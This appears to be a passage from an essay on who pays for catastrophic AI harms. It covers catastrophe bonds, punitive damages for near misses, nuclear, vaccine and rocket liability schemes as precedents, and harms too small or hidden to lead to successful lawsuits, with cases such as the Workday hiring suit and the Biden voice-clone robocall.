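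A catastrophe bond avoids the risk that the payer will be unable to pay what it owes by collecting the money in advance. Investors put their money in a trust and receive unusually high interest. If a specified catastrophe happens, the money goes to the insurer that issued the bond. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

That security is expensive. If investors wanted 3% a year above a safe return, a $500 million bond against the valve disaster would cost $15 million a year to cover an expected loss of $500,000. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues. Some scholars hope that the price of an AI catastrophe bond would at least reveal investors' estimate of the risk. But investors know much less than the developer does, so someone would first have to pay for a careful assessment of the model, which is most of the work of estimating the risk.

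A bond works best with a trigger that anyone can observe, such as an earthquake's magnitude, but Leung and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on one for AI. If the trigger were an outage lasting more than a day, investors would lose nothing when a model stayed online but gave dangerous instructions.

They expect simpler measures to come first. Customers can already reduce the shared risk by keeping a second supplier, if they test that the replacement works. CSIS would start with a federal database of AI incidents, the cheapest of its four recommendations. The database would help insurers estimate risks, but it wouldn't make losses independent, and the capital would still be expensive.

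### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable disasters before they happen. When a smaller accident shows that a disaster was possible, courts would add punitive damages to the award, large enough to make up for the losses they could not collect after a disaster. A developer that can't pay $20 billion after a disaster can still pay for the smaller accidents.

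Suppose a developer owns $2 billion and has no indemnity. If the agent caused the disaster, $18 billion of the harm would go unpaid, an expected loss of $18 million a year. Suppose also that the same weakness causes a small flood about once every five years, with damage of $1 million. Charging the developer another $90 million for each small flood would make it bear the missing $18 million a year. If the safeguard halved the chance of both small and large floods, it would then save the developer about $10 million a year, and the developer would install it. The developer could pay the full $91 million for a small flood, so its inability to pay for the whole disaster would no longer matter.

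The idea is clever, and it needs no insurer, bond market or legislature that can foresee the details. It also gives the owners of flooded basements a strong reason to sue, which could reveal a developer's near misses.

Weil's proposal faces serious obstacles. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would have to persuade them to drop that requirement. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution. At nine times compensatory damages, each small flood would cost the developer an extra $9 million instead of $90 million, and the safeguard would save it about $2 million a year, which isn't enough. The punitive award against Tesla was a little under five times the compensatory one.

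A court would also need to know the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $9 million. Experts for each side would give very different estimates, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

Weil's proposal also assumes that small accidents come from the same weakness as large ones. Punitive damages for small accidents encourage a developer to prevent those accidents, which it might do with a cheap fix that would be useless in a disaster. To address this, Weil would aim the damages at the accidents whose prevention would most reduce the larger risk. But some catastrophes may happen without smaller accidents first. For example, a model that helps someone design a biological weapon might never have caused a lawsuit before.

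Transferring liability can undo the effect of punitive damages on the developer. This would happen if the utility's indemnity covered them, at least in states that allow such coverage. The punitive damages would also go to the owners of the flooded basements, and the developer would still have only $2 billion to compensate residents hurt in an actual disaster.

Trout and colleagues note that some scholars want to limit or abolish punitive damages for AI harms because unpredictable awards make liability harder to insure. Punitive damages would do the most good where insurance is unavailable anyway and the most harm where insurers could otherwise cover ordinary claims, so a court would have to tell the two situations apart.

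### What an insurer's refusal shows

A use that nobody will insure is not necessarily too dangerous to permit. Two of the firms described earlier had the same 1% chance of losing $1 million, but one had to pay ten times as much as the other because its losses would coincide with everyone else's. An insurer may refuse cover because the risk is high, but also because capital is expensive, because it lacks data or experts, or because it has decided that a small market isn't worth the trouble.

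Cyber insurance is the usual comparison for AI insurance. EconoFact notes that cyber insurers had no reliable loss history, that the threats kept changing, and that checking a company's defenses often required intrusive access to its systems. Insurers would have these reasons for caution with a careful company as much as with a reckless one. Leung and colleagues similarly describe exclusions as a market response, not a finding that the risk is uninsurable. One insurer excludes some failures that another advertises cover for.

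Insurers also withdraw cover all at once after a shock. After September 11 they excluded terrorism from many policies. Lenders and lessors required that cover, so aircraft were grounded and construction projects stopped, including many for buildings that were unlikely targets.

An offer of insurance doesn't prove that a use is safe either. An insurer with a $50 million limit has no money at stake in the other $19.95 billion of the utility's disaster, so its inspectors have little reason to ask about it. The risks that insurers cover also don't closely match the recorded harms. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study which found that model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as the world changes, caused none of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products claim to cover drift, but only three claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

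An insurer's refusal to cover the customer means that nobody has agreed to pay for losses beyond the customer's own assets. The developer therefore can't rely on the transfer of liability, whatever the insurer's reasons.

The developer should ask why an insurer declined, because the reasons still matter when it decides whether to permit the use. It learns nothing about the utility from an exclusion that applies to every policy. It learns much more if an insurer covers other water networks, sends an engineer to look at this one and then declines. The Michigan insurer that refused to cover a station with unprotected steel tanks from 1975 did so because of those tanks. If an insurer declines because the developer won't let anyone inspect the safeguard, the developer can solve that problem by allowing an inspection.

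## What happened when governments took over liability in other industries?

When insurers refuse a risk and the customer is too small to bear it, a government may take it on. The US government did this for nuclear power in 1957, for vaccines in 1976 and 1986, and for commercial rockets in 1988. Each time, Congress feared that without protection, companies would leave the business or never enter it.

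### Nuclear power

In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for an accident, and the companies said they would stay out unless Congress limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the total liability for one accident at $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million.

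Congress later moved the government's share to the industry. From 1975, it required the owners of all large reactors to contribute after an accident at any one of them. By November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its license, these contributions and private insurance would together provide more than $560 million, and the government's share for large reactors fell to zero. This history comes from a draft Nuclear Regulatory Commission report attached to Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021), in which the commission's chairman approved the draft.

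Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers for large reactors.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the plant where it happened | $500 million |
| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, equally | Up to $15.0 billion, or $158 million a reactor |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners | Up to about $750 million |
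| Anything above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | Not set |

The first layer of insurance costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners can pay the second layer in yearly installments of at most $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting all of it would take more than six years.

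In exchange for the cap, owners must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. A claimant then has to prove the injury, its cost and its cause, but not that anyone was careless.

The second layer gives an owner little direct reason to be careful. After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay $500 million and each reactor would owe $100 million, including the one that caused the accident. The mutual of five developers has the same problem, but here the careless member pays 1% of the loss instead of 20%. The other owners have a strong reason to watch it, though, and they do. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the mutual that insures the plants themselves requires its members to join an industry body that inspects them. Once, when a utility ignored its warnings, that body went to the utility's board and to the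 NRC, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

The largest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, including $29 million in expenses, out of $140 million available. The accident did no detectable harm to anyone's health, so it tested how quickly the scheme could pay more than how much it could pay. Cleaning up the reactor cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid.

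No American accident has reached the second layer. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, would have far exceeded it. The Congressional Research Service estimates the damage to the public at more than $90 billion, against a limit of $47.8 billion for a similar American accident.

A government can end up paying for damage even when the company is legally liable for all of it, as happened in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Japanese law set no cap on the operator's liability but required it to hold only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security. By late 2025, evacuees had received over ¥11 trillion, roughly 90 times as much, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an industry publication. The money came through a new state-backed fund, and auditors expect the operator to need up to 42 years to repay its share.

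### What the nuclear cap is worth

An owner that doesn't have to insure against the largest losses saves money every year, whether or not an accident happens. Economists have tried to estimate the saving.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident to work out how likely losses of other sizes were. From this they calculated what insurance above the liability limit would cost. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on the paper, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) used engineering studies of the chance and cost of accidents instead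 of premiums.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
| --- | --- |
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after the cap rose in 1988 | $22 million |
| The same figure with Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | $2.2 million to $5.5 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | $600,000 |

The budget office's $600,000 figure is hard to check. The published explanation describes an accident that causes $500 billion in damage about three times in 100 million years, which works out to only $15,000 a year. Either the rest comes from smaller, more likely accidents that the explanation leaves out, or there is a mistake somewhere. The office thought that even a subsidy ten times larger would add only about 1% to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

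Anthony Heyes later rejected both estimates based on premiums, including his own. In the magazine *Regulation* (2002), he pointed out that the method assumes someone at the insurance company knows the true odds of a disaster. Heyes thought nobody did, and called this "symmetric ignorance."

Geoffrey Rothwell, coauthor of the 1990 estimate, also came to doubt it. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "Subsidy"*, quotes his later conclusion that the act had involved no direct subsidy. It also reports the argument that victims do better under the act because a utility without the scheme would go bankrupt. That is a fair point about compensation, but a subsidy need not involve a payment to victims. Heyes, answering an earlier claim that no actual subsidy exists until an accident exceeds the cap, noted that a driver would be better off if the government paid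 for their car insurance, even if they never crashed.

### Who lets a reactor run

The NRC decides whether a reactor may operate, and that decision is separate from who pays. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the relationship between the two in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Two organizations and forty people who lived near two planned plants had sued, arguing that the liability cap unconstitutionally limited what they could recover. A trial judge agreed and added that the cap encouraged irresponsibility.

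The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the cap did not alter "the rigor and integrity" of the licensing process. He added that utilities had their own reason to be careful, because an accident might cause them the largest losses of anyone and bankrupt them.

However, the neighbors could sue because the trial judge had found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the act. The act removed the main reason companies had for not building reactors, though it did not make any reactor legal.

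Heyes was more skeptical than Burger about relying on the regulator. Because owners are almost free of liability for the worst accidents, the NRC has to stop them from skimping on safety, but any regulator leaves plants some discretion. In a Canadian court case over a similar liability cap, an economist testified that an internal memo showed the operator, Ontario Hydro, weighing the cost of extra safety measures and looking for cheaper alternatives.

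Congress seems to have had the same worry about the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department covers all their liability for accidents, so it can by law fine them for safety violations, and their employees can face criminal charges for knowing and willful ones.

### The swine flu vaccine

In January 1976 an official at the Center for Disease Control warned in a memo that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business, according to the chronology in *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Soon afterwards, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught swine flu, and the government decided to vaccinate the country. At the end of July the vaccine makers' insurers told officials that they could not cover the vaccine on any terms.

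Within two weeks, Congress passed the *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976*, which required people injured by the vaccine to bring their claims against the United States. The act also required that they receive information about their legal rights. In a 1984 case about the program, Chief Judge Stapleton explained that Congress had relieved the companies of liability to encourage them to supply the vaccine.

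The epidemic never came. Dozens of vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that weakens the muscles, and the government stopped the program on December 16 after 45 million vaccinations, as Klein recounts for History.com. By December 1978, people had filed more than 3,000 claims against the government for a total of $3.16 billion, and it had paid 11 of them, for a total of $36,600, according to *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* by GAO, Congress's auditor. Claimed amounts are a poor measure of actual losses, but even a tenth of the total would have exceeded the vaccine makers' combined $230 million of liability insurance.

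The insurers had refused before the national campaign vaccinated anyone, so they can't have been reacting to Guillain-Barré syndrome. They were worried about mass lawsuits in general, and that worry turned out to be justified.

The payer and the regulator are harder to separate in the swine flu campaign than in nuclear power. One federal department planned the campaign, bought and tested the vaccine, and urged people to take it, and the government then paid the claims. In another review, *The Swine Flu Program*, the auditors said that Congress should consider taking on all of the liability in future if the department kept rigorously testing every batch. Accepting liability was therefore no substitute for testing. Officials also stopped the campaign because of the medical risk, even though it had already been settled who would pay.

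### Childhood vaccines after 1986

The next crisis concerned the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which many parents blamed for brain damage. Lawsuits against its makers rose from a handful in the late 1970s to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

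Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. Under the act, a person with a vaccine injury must first apply to a federal program, which doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was at fault. For injuries on an official list that appear within a set time, the program presumes that the vaccine was the cause. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, which have totaled more than $5 billion. Claimants unhappy with the result can still go to court, but only on limited grounds.

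In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 bars all claims against manufacturers over a vaccine's design. Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures as a baby after receiving Lederle's vaccine. When the federal compensation program rejected her claim, her family sued, arguing that Lederle should have sold a safer design. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, pointed to other protections, including federal monitoring of side effects and the regulator's power to withdraw a license.

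Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, not whether its maker could have designed a better one. She argued that without lawsuits, nobody would make companies keep up with the science. Licensing does not fully replace liability, because it sets a minimum that liability can reward a company for exceeding. The FDA licensed a vaccine with fewer side effects for use in infants in 1996, ten years after the act. Japan had been using that type since 1981, but it is hard to say whether more lawsuits would have brought it to American children sooner.

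The evidence on prices favors the scheme. By 1986 Lederle was charging about $11 a dose and setting aside about $8 of that for lawsuits. The new tax began at $4.56 a dose and is now $2.25 for a vaccine against the same three diseases. The economist Richard Manning found in 1994 that litigation costs explained most of the earlier price increase.

The evidence on new vaccines is encouraging but less specific. In a 2004 paper, the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 act, a federal recommendation to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare's decision to pay for flu shots. Finkelstein estimated that together they were associated with about 2.5 times as many new clinical trials a year for the affected diseases. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the act's legal protection from the effects of the other two policies.

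A separate program covers COVID vaccines and other emergency products. People apply to it for compensation instead of suing the maker, but it has paid far less. By June 2024 it had paid 51 people a total of nearly $6.5 million, of which $6.1 million was mostly for injuries from the 2009 H1N1 flu vaccine, according to ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*. Both programs protect the makers, but injured people do much better under one than the other, so a government that takes over liability must also decide how generously to compensate them.

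### Commercial rockets

A rocket that strays over a town could cause more damage than its owner can pay for. American launch companies also compete with foreign ones whose governments promise unlimited cover. In 1988 Congress therefore divided the risk into three tiers, which Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, in *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, describe:

1. The launch company insures itself against the "maximum probable loss", up to $500 million for harm to outsiders and $100 million for government property.
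2. The government may pay claims by outsiders above that amount, up to $1.5 billion in 1988 dollars, or roughly $3 billion in 2015 dollars.
3. The launch company is liable for the rest.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss for each launch from data on the rocket, its payload and its path. For harm to outsiders, the rules exclude losses with a probability below 1 in 10 million. The water utility's disaster, at 1 in 1,000 a year, would be far above that cutoff.

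The second tier doesn't cover willful misconduct, pays only if Congress appropriates the money, and expires in September 2028 unless Congress renews it again. As of 2015, the government had never had to pay under it, and by September 2024 the FAA had licensed 730 launches. That record is good but short for estimating a 1-in-10-million risk.

Congress's auditors have criticized the FAA's calculations of maximum probable loss as outdated. If the FAA underestimates the loss, the government takes on risk that the company should have insured, and if it overestimates, companies pay for insurance they don't need.

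The FAA also decides whether the launch may happen. It requires insurance, but a company that buys the full $500 million policy still can't launch if it fails the safety review.

If the space scheme applied to the utility's $20 billion disaster, insurers would pay $500 million and the government about $3 billion. The utility, which has $2 billion in assets, would still owe over $16 billion. The scheme suits an industry whose plausible accidents are much smaller.

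### Did the transfer replace the license?

In all three industries, the government was already licensing the activity when it took over some of the liability.

| Activity | Who allows it | Licensing began | Transfer began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | NRC, formerly the Atomic Energy Commission | 1954 | 1957 |
| Vaccines | FDA and its predecessors | 1902 | 1976 and 1986 |
| Commercial launches | FAA | 1984 | 1988 |

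These cases support the claim that the transfer of liability accompanied licensing and did not replace it. No company in any of them got permission because somebody else had agreed to pay. The strongest objection is that regulators sometimes make liability cover a condition of the license, as the FAA does, but cover alone is not enough to get one.

The licenses don't cover every risk. The FAA's review protects people on the ground, but Congress has restricted the agency's power to make safety rules for passengers until the end of 2027. Sotomayor's complaint about vaccine design concerns a similar gap. Where a license doesn't cover a risk, transferring liability can remove the only other pressure on the company to reduce it.

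The transfers also changed which activities took place, as the Duke Power case shows. Fear of lawsuits can stop a company from going ahead, and Congress deliberately removed that check because it wanted reactors, vaccines and rockets. Supporters of the nuclear liability cap have often argued that nobody would build a plant without it. Heyes replies that this may be true but doesn't justify the cap, since someone still has to show that the plants are worth having. Congress at least debated that question in public before it voted, whereas a customer and a developer don't have to do so before agreeing on an indemnity.

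### Copying the schemes for AI

Trout's 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent proposes that developers of the most advanced models bear liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the size of the loss, the type of failure, or whether the event involved something like a biological weapon or critical infrastructure. The liability would have three features taken from nuclear law:

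- **Strict.** Victims wouldn't have to show that the developer was careless.
- **Exclusive.** Only the developer would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue and insurers wouldn't cover the same accident several times.
- **Limited.** A cap would keep premiums affordable. Trout suggests that raising it far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

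Developers would also have to buy insurance. Trout's reasons include the judgment-proof problem and a "winner's curse", in which the companies that most underestimate the danger race ahead. Premiums would make even optimistic developers pay now for a distant, uncertain loss. Few could cover such losses alone, so insurers would have to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, and would then share the gains from inspections and safety research.

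Nuclear law puts liability on the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it. Trout puts liability on the AI developer, who is closer to the designer. This departure from the precedent looks right. The World Nuclear Association defends the nuclear rule because an operator spends years helping to build its plant and then monitors every detail of how it works. A water utility that rents an AI model has no comparable knowledge of the model. Under Trout's scheme, the developer would therefore remain liable for the valves despite the utility's offer.

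Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government promise to cover losses too big for any insurer, charge developers fees based on their risk, and return the fees to the industry as research funding. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages because it would lead to fewer lawsuits and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce, if the risks can be priced accurately.

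Trout and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in July 2026, in which insurers, the industry and the government would pay in turn. They argue that a government will probably pay after a disaster anyway, but if it promises support in advance, it can ask for something in return, such as security requirements, transparency or premiums. They also note that the nuclear scheme has made the government a small profit. They describe the government as the third layer of nuclear insurance, but for large reactors Congress has now committed only to consider paying.

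The industry layer would be difficult to copy for AI. It works for nuclear power because 95 reactors can each owe $158 million. If five AI developers each owed the same, they would raise $790 million. Matching the nuclear total would take $3 billion from each, and they would have to pay it just as their revenue fell. Compulsory insurance would also be difficult, because private insurers offer so little cover for AI. At levels near Trout's $200 billion cap, the government would provide most of the cover from the first day, as it did for reactors in 1957.

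### Who would issue the license?

No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators powers over general-purpose models, but a developer doesn't need a license before releasing one. A government that copied only the financial half of Price-Anderson would therefore remove one check on developers without having the other, licensing, in place. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that a badly designed backstop would create severe moral hazard. In a 2024 paper, Trout says that liability and insurance can't fully substitute for regulation.

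One reply is that the government that pays for the damage can also do the licensing. The forum post *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* describes a precedent in the anti-terrorism industry. Under the SAFETY Act, the Department of Homeland Security reviews products such as metal detectors and baggage scanners. If it approves one, it caps the seller's liability after a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance it requires the seller to carry. The review exists to grant this protection. An AI agency could likewise offer a cap only to developers that let it inspect their models.

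This would be much better than an unconditional shield like the one in the Illinois bill, which requires only published reports. But a voluntary scheme attracts developers who expect to pass, and those who think their models are already safe enough may not join. Making insurance compulsory would close that gap, and the government would then effectively have a licensing system. It would also need staff who could judge a new model in weeks, because developers replace their models every few months, whereas a reactor runs for decades.

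### Estimating the worst loss

The second objection is that nobody can say how bad or how likely an AI catastrophe would be. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) regards nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI's catastrophic risks can seem unclear in comparison. Reactor owners can model their accidents, and in license renewal applications they estimate that the most extreme one would cause between $6 billion and $57 billion in economic costs outside the plant.

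The objection is weaker than it seems when applied to the cap. Insurers in 1957 had almost no accidents to learn from either, and Congress set the cap by adding a round sum to whatever insurance was available. Burger admitted that any cap would be somewhat arbitrary. The scheme has worked for nearly 70 years even though estimates of the subsidy have differed by a factor of more than 30.

Risk-based fees, which Trout's companion paper depends on, and maximum probable loss would be much harder to calculate for AI than for rockets or reactors. The FAA knows how much fuel a rocket carries and where the debris could fall. A reactor stays in one place and contains a known amount of radioactive material. A general-purpose model has no fixed location and thousands of uses, and the same model could answer a travel agency's customers and help someone make a weapon. Insurers and victims might also argue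 for years over whether a loss counts as an "AI incident", a difficulty that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises about applying nuclear insurance to AI.

Both objections are weaker for a defined use than for a model as a whole. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a version of Price-Anderson, with medical risk tools and self-driving vehicles as examples. Regulators already oversee products in those areas, and the possible accidents resemble ones that happen now. Engineers could similarly estimate how much of a town would flood if the agent opened every valve at once, even if they couldn't say how likely it was to do so.

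If the government offered tomorrow to pay for the utility's disaster, the residents could count on $20 billion that the utility doesn't have. But the officials who oversee drinking water know about pipes and contamination. Nobody in government would have examined the agent, so the developer's review would be the only one.

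## Which harms would never produce a successful lawsuit?

A flood is the kind of accident that leads to lawsuits, because residents know it happened and their losses are big enough to interest a lawyer. If the government had promised to pay, it would pay their claims. But some harms never lead to a successful claim, so an indemnity doesn't compensate the victims, however rich the payer is. Those harms cost the developer and the payer nothing, so neither has a financial reason to prevent them.

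### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose an advertiser uses an AI agent to send picture messages. A fault makes the agent send so many that 10 million strangers each use up $20 of prepaid phone data, a total loss of $200 million. Each of them might win a claim for $20, but filing it would cost more than that in fees and lost time, so nobody sues. The advertiser had promised to cover any claim against the developer, but it pays nothing because there are no claims.

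Suppose also that a limit on the number of messages would have cost $1 million and prevented the whole loss. Without lawsuits, the limit would have saved neither the developer nor the advertiser any money. If one recipient in 1,000 had insisted on a refund, the refunds would have totaled $200,000. The limit would have paid for itself only if at least one in 200 had insisted.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) describes a general version of this problem. If victims each lose 100 and a lawsuit costs 200, they won't sue, and injurers who know this won't take even a very cheap precaution. Some lawsuits would be worth their cost to society because they would make injurers careful, but no single victim gains by bringing one.

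Losses like this reached court in a 2004 case about loans against tax refunds, which Feldman summarizes in *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc*. The 17 million borrowers each sought $15 to $30 and sued as a group. Judge Richard Posner's opinion explained that they would not have sued separately because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30."

### Other reasons a claim fails

People who lose a lot of money may not know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Even a victim who suspects AI would struggle to show which of several models wrote the phishing email.

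Sometimes the victim knows who caused the harm, but the law doesn't treat the harm as an injury. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, so courts usually reject claims for pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or property damage. If the utility's agent caused a flood that damaged one shop and closed the street, that shop's owner could sue, but neighboring owners who lost only a week's sales usually couldn't. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that damage to the information environment and interference in elections don't translate easily into the injuries that courts recognize.

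It is also hard to sue over surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a US surveillance program that they thought covered their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. The program's secrecy made that nearly impossible to show. A government that wants AI for domestic surveillance could therefore offer the developer an indemnity and expect to pay very little.

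Some harms appear too late for a lawsuit. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, a claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. AI developers are unlikely to keep their logs that long.

Other victims can't sue because of who they are or whom they would have to sue. The US government has sovereign immunity, so people can sue it only if it consents. It has consented to many negligence claims, but not to those that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. A foreign victim could try suing the developer in an American court, but that is expensive, and contractors that build to the government's specifications sometimes share its immunity.

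People who aren't yet born can't sue, and courts may reject their claims once they can. In *Enright v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1991), a family blamed a girl's disabilities on a drug her grandmother had taken while pregnant. New York's highest court rejected the claim, partly because it saw no clear limit on liability to later generations.

### Multiplying the damages

The usual economic remedy is the one Shavell suggested, raising the damages in the cases that do reach court. If only a fraction q of harms leads to payment, the court multiplies the damages by 1/q. An injurer who causes harm h then pays h/q with probability q, so the expected payment is

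q × (h/q) = h

which is the full harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They allow a possible exception for malicious acts.

Craswell (1999) gives a similar example in *Deterrence and Damages*. A firm has a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, and it could change its operations so that the leak would do only $5 million. The change would reduce expected damage by $10,000. If the firm expects to pay for only a quarter of leaks, the change saves it $2,500 on average, so it won't spend $5,000 on it. Quadrupling the damages awarded brings the saving back to $10,000.

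The table applies the multiplier to the 10 million phone users.

| Share who sue and win | Multiplier | Award for a $20 loss | Total payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | $80 | $200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $200 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Nobody | Undefined | None | Nothing |

The arithmetic works until the last row, but the remedy would stop working well before that. A $20,000 award for a $20 loss would attract everyone else who got the messages, and if all 10 million won the same amount, the developer would owe $200 billion. To avoid this, the court would have to know how many people would sue.

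The two sides would also fight over q. Craswell calculates that when the harm is $5 million, a defendant who persuades the court that q is 25% rather than 20% saves $5 million. Without a multiplier, winning the whole case would save the same amount. Smaller values of q are harder to estimate, and mistaking 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 1,000 would cut the award by 90%. Craswell adds that juries may refuse to impose penalties that look too large, and that many defendants couldn't pay them.

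Large multipliers are even harder to obtain because American law normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Calandrillo (2012) objects that an injurer can also escape liability by luck. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor had bought a car as new that BMW had repainted. The jury put the loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, apparently because BMW had sold about 1,000 such cars. That is close to the calculation the economists recommend. Alabama's highest court halved the award, but the US Supreme Court still found it "grossly excessive" at 500 times the loss, as the Federalist Society recounts.

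### Hiring software

More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, and some of that software helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley and four other applicants have sued the company, alleging that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday is in the developer's position, the employers are its customers, and the applicants are the third parties. If the tools are biased, the same bias could affect applicants at hundreds of employers, and most of those applicants would never know.

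The court has sided with the applicants on two points. Akin Gump, a law firm, reports in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) that the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent" because the employers had plausibly given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court also provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Workday objected that their qualifications differed. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court answered that they had all suffered the same injury, being "denied the right to compete on equal footing."

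More than 15,000 people joined the case, and in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday adds that the applicants' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation.

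These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear them on March 9, 2027. No court has found the tools biased. But a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the software or a recruiter was responsible. The people who suspected surveillance in the Clapper case were in much the same position.

The multiplier would not work for the age claim, because federal age discrimination law at most doubles a worker's lost pay. Law and the Workplace reports that there may be millions of eligible applicants. If there were three million, the 15,000 who joined would be 0.5% of them, and the formula would multiply their damages by 200. An employer that had promised to indemnify Workday would therefore pay for only a small part of any harm, even if everyone who joined won.

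### A cloned voice

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls, and an AI tool had imitated the voice.

A voter who got the call lost a minute and perhaps some trust in the next recording of a politician. Courts don't assign a dollar value to that trust, so h in the formula is close to zero, and multiplying it makes little difference. Voters who weren't called but now doubt genuine recordings have no legal claim against anyone.

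The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls, fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Several voters also sued, using a federal law that lets people claim $500 for an illegal robocall whether or not it harmed them. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025. The company whose software cloned the voice was not fined, so a customer's promise to indemnify it against the fines would have cost the customer nothing.

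Victims of deepfake fraud have a measurable, legally recognized loss and a clear claim against the criminal, but they often can't find the criminal. They would have a harder case against the developer, because they'd have to identify the tool and show that the developer should have prevented its misuse.

### What class actions and public enforcers have achieved

Craswell also suggests raising q, the chance that a firm has to pay for harm it causes, when it is low. Suppose a firm caused $5 million of harm and could pay at most $10 million. If it expected to pay in a quarter of cases, the right award would be $20 million, which it doesn't have. If better enforcement made it pay in half of cases, $10 million would be enough.

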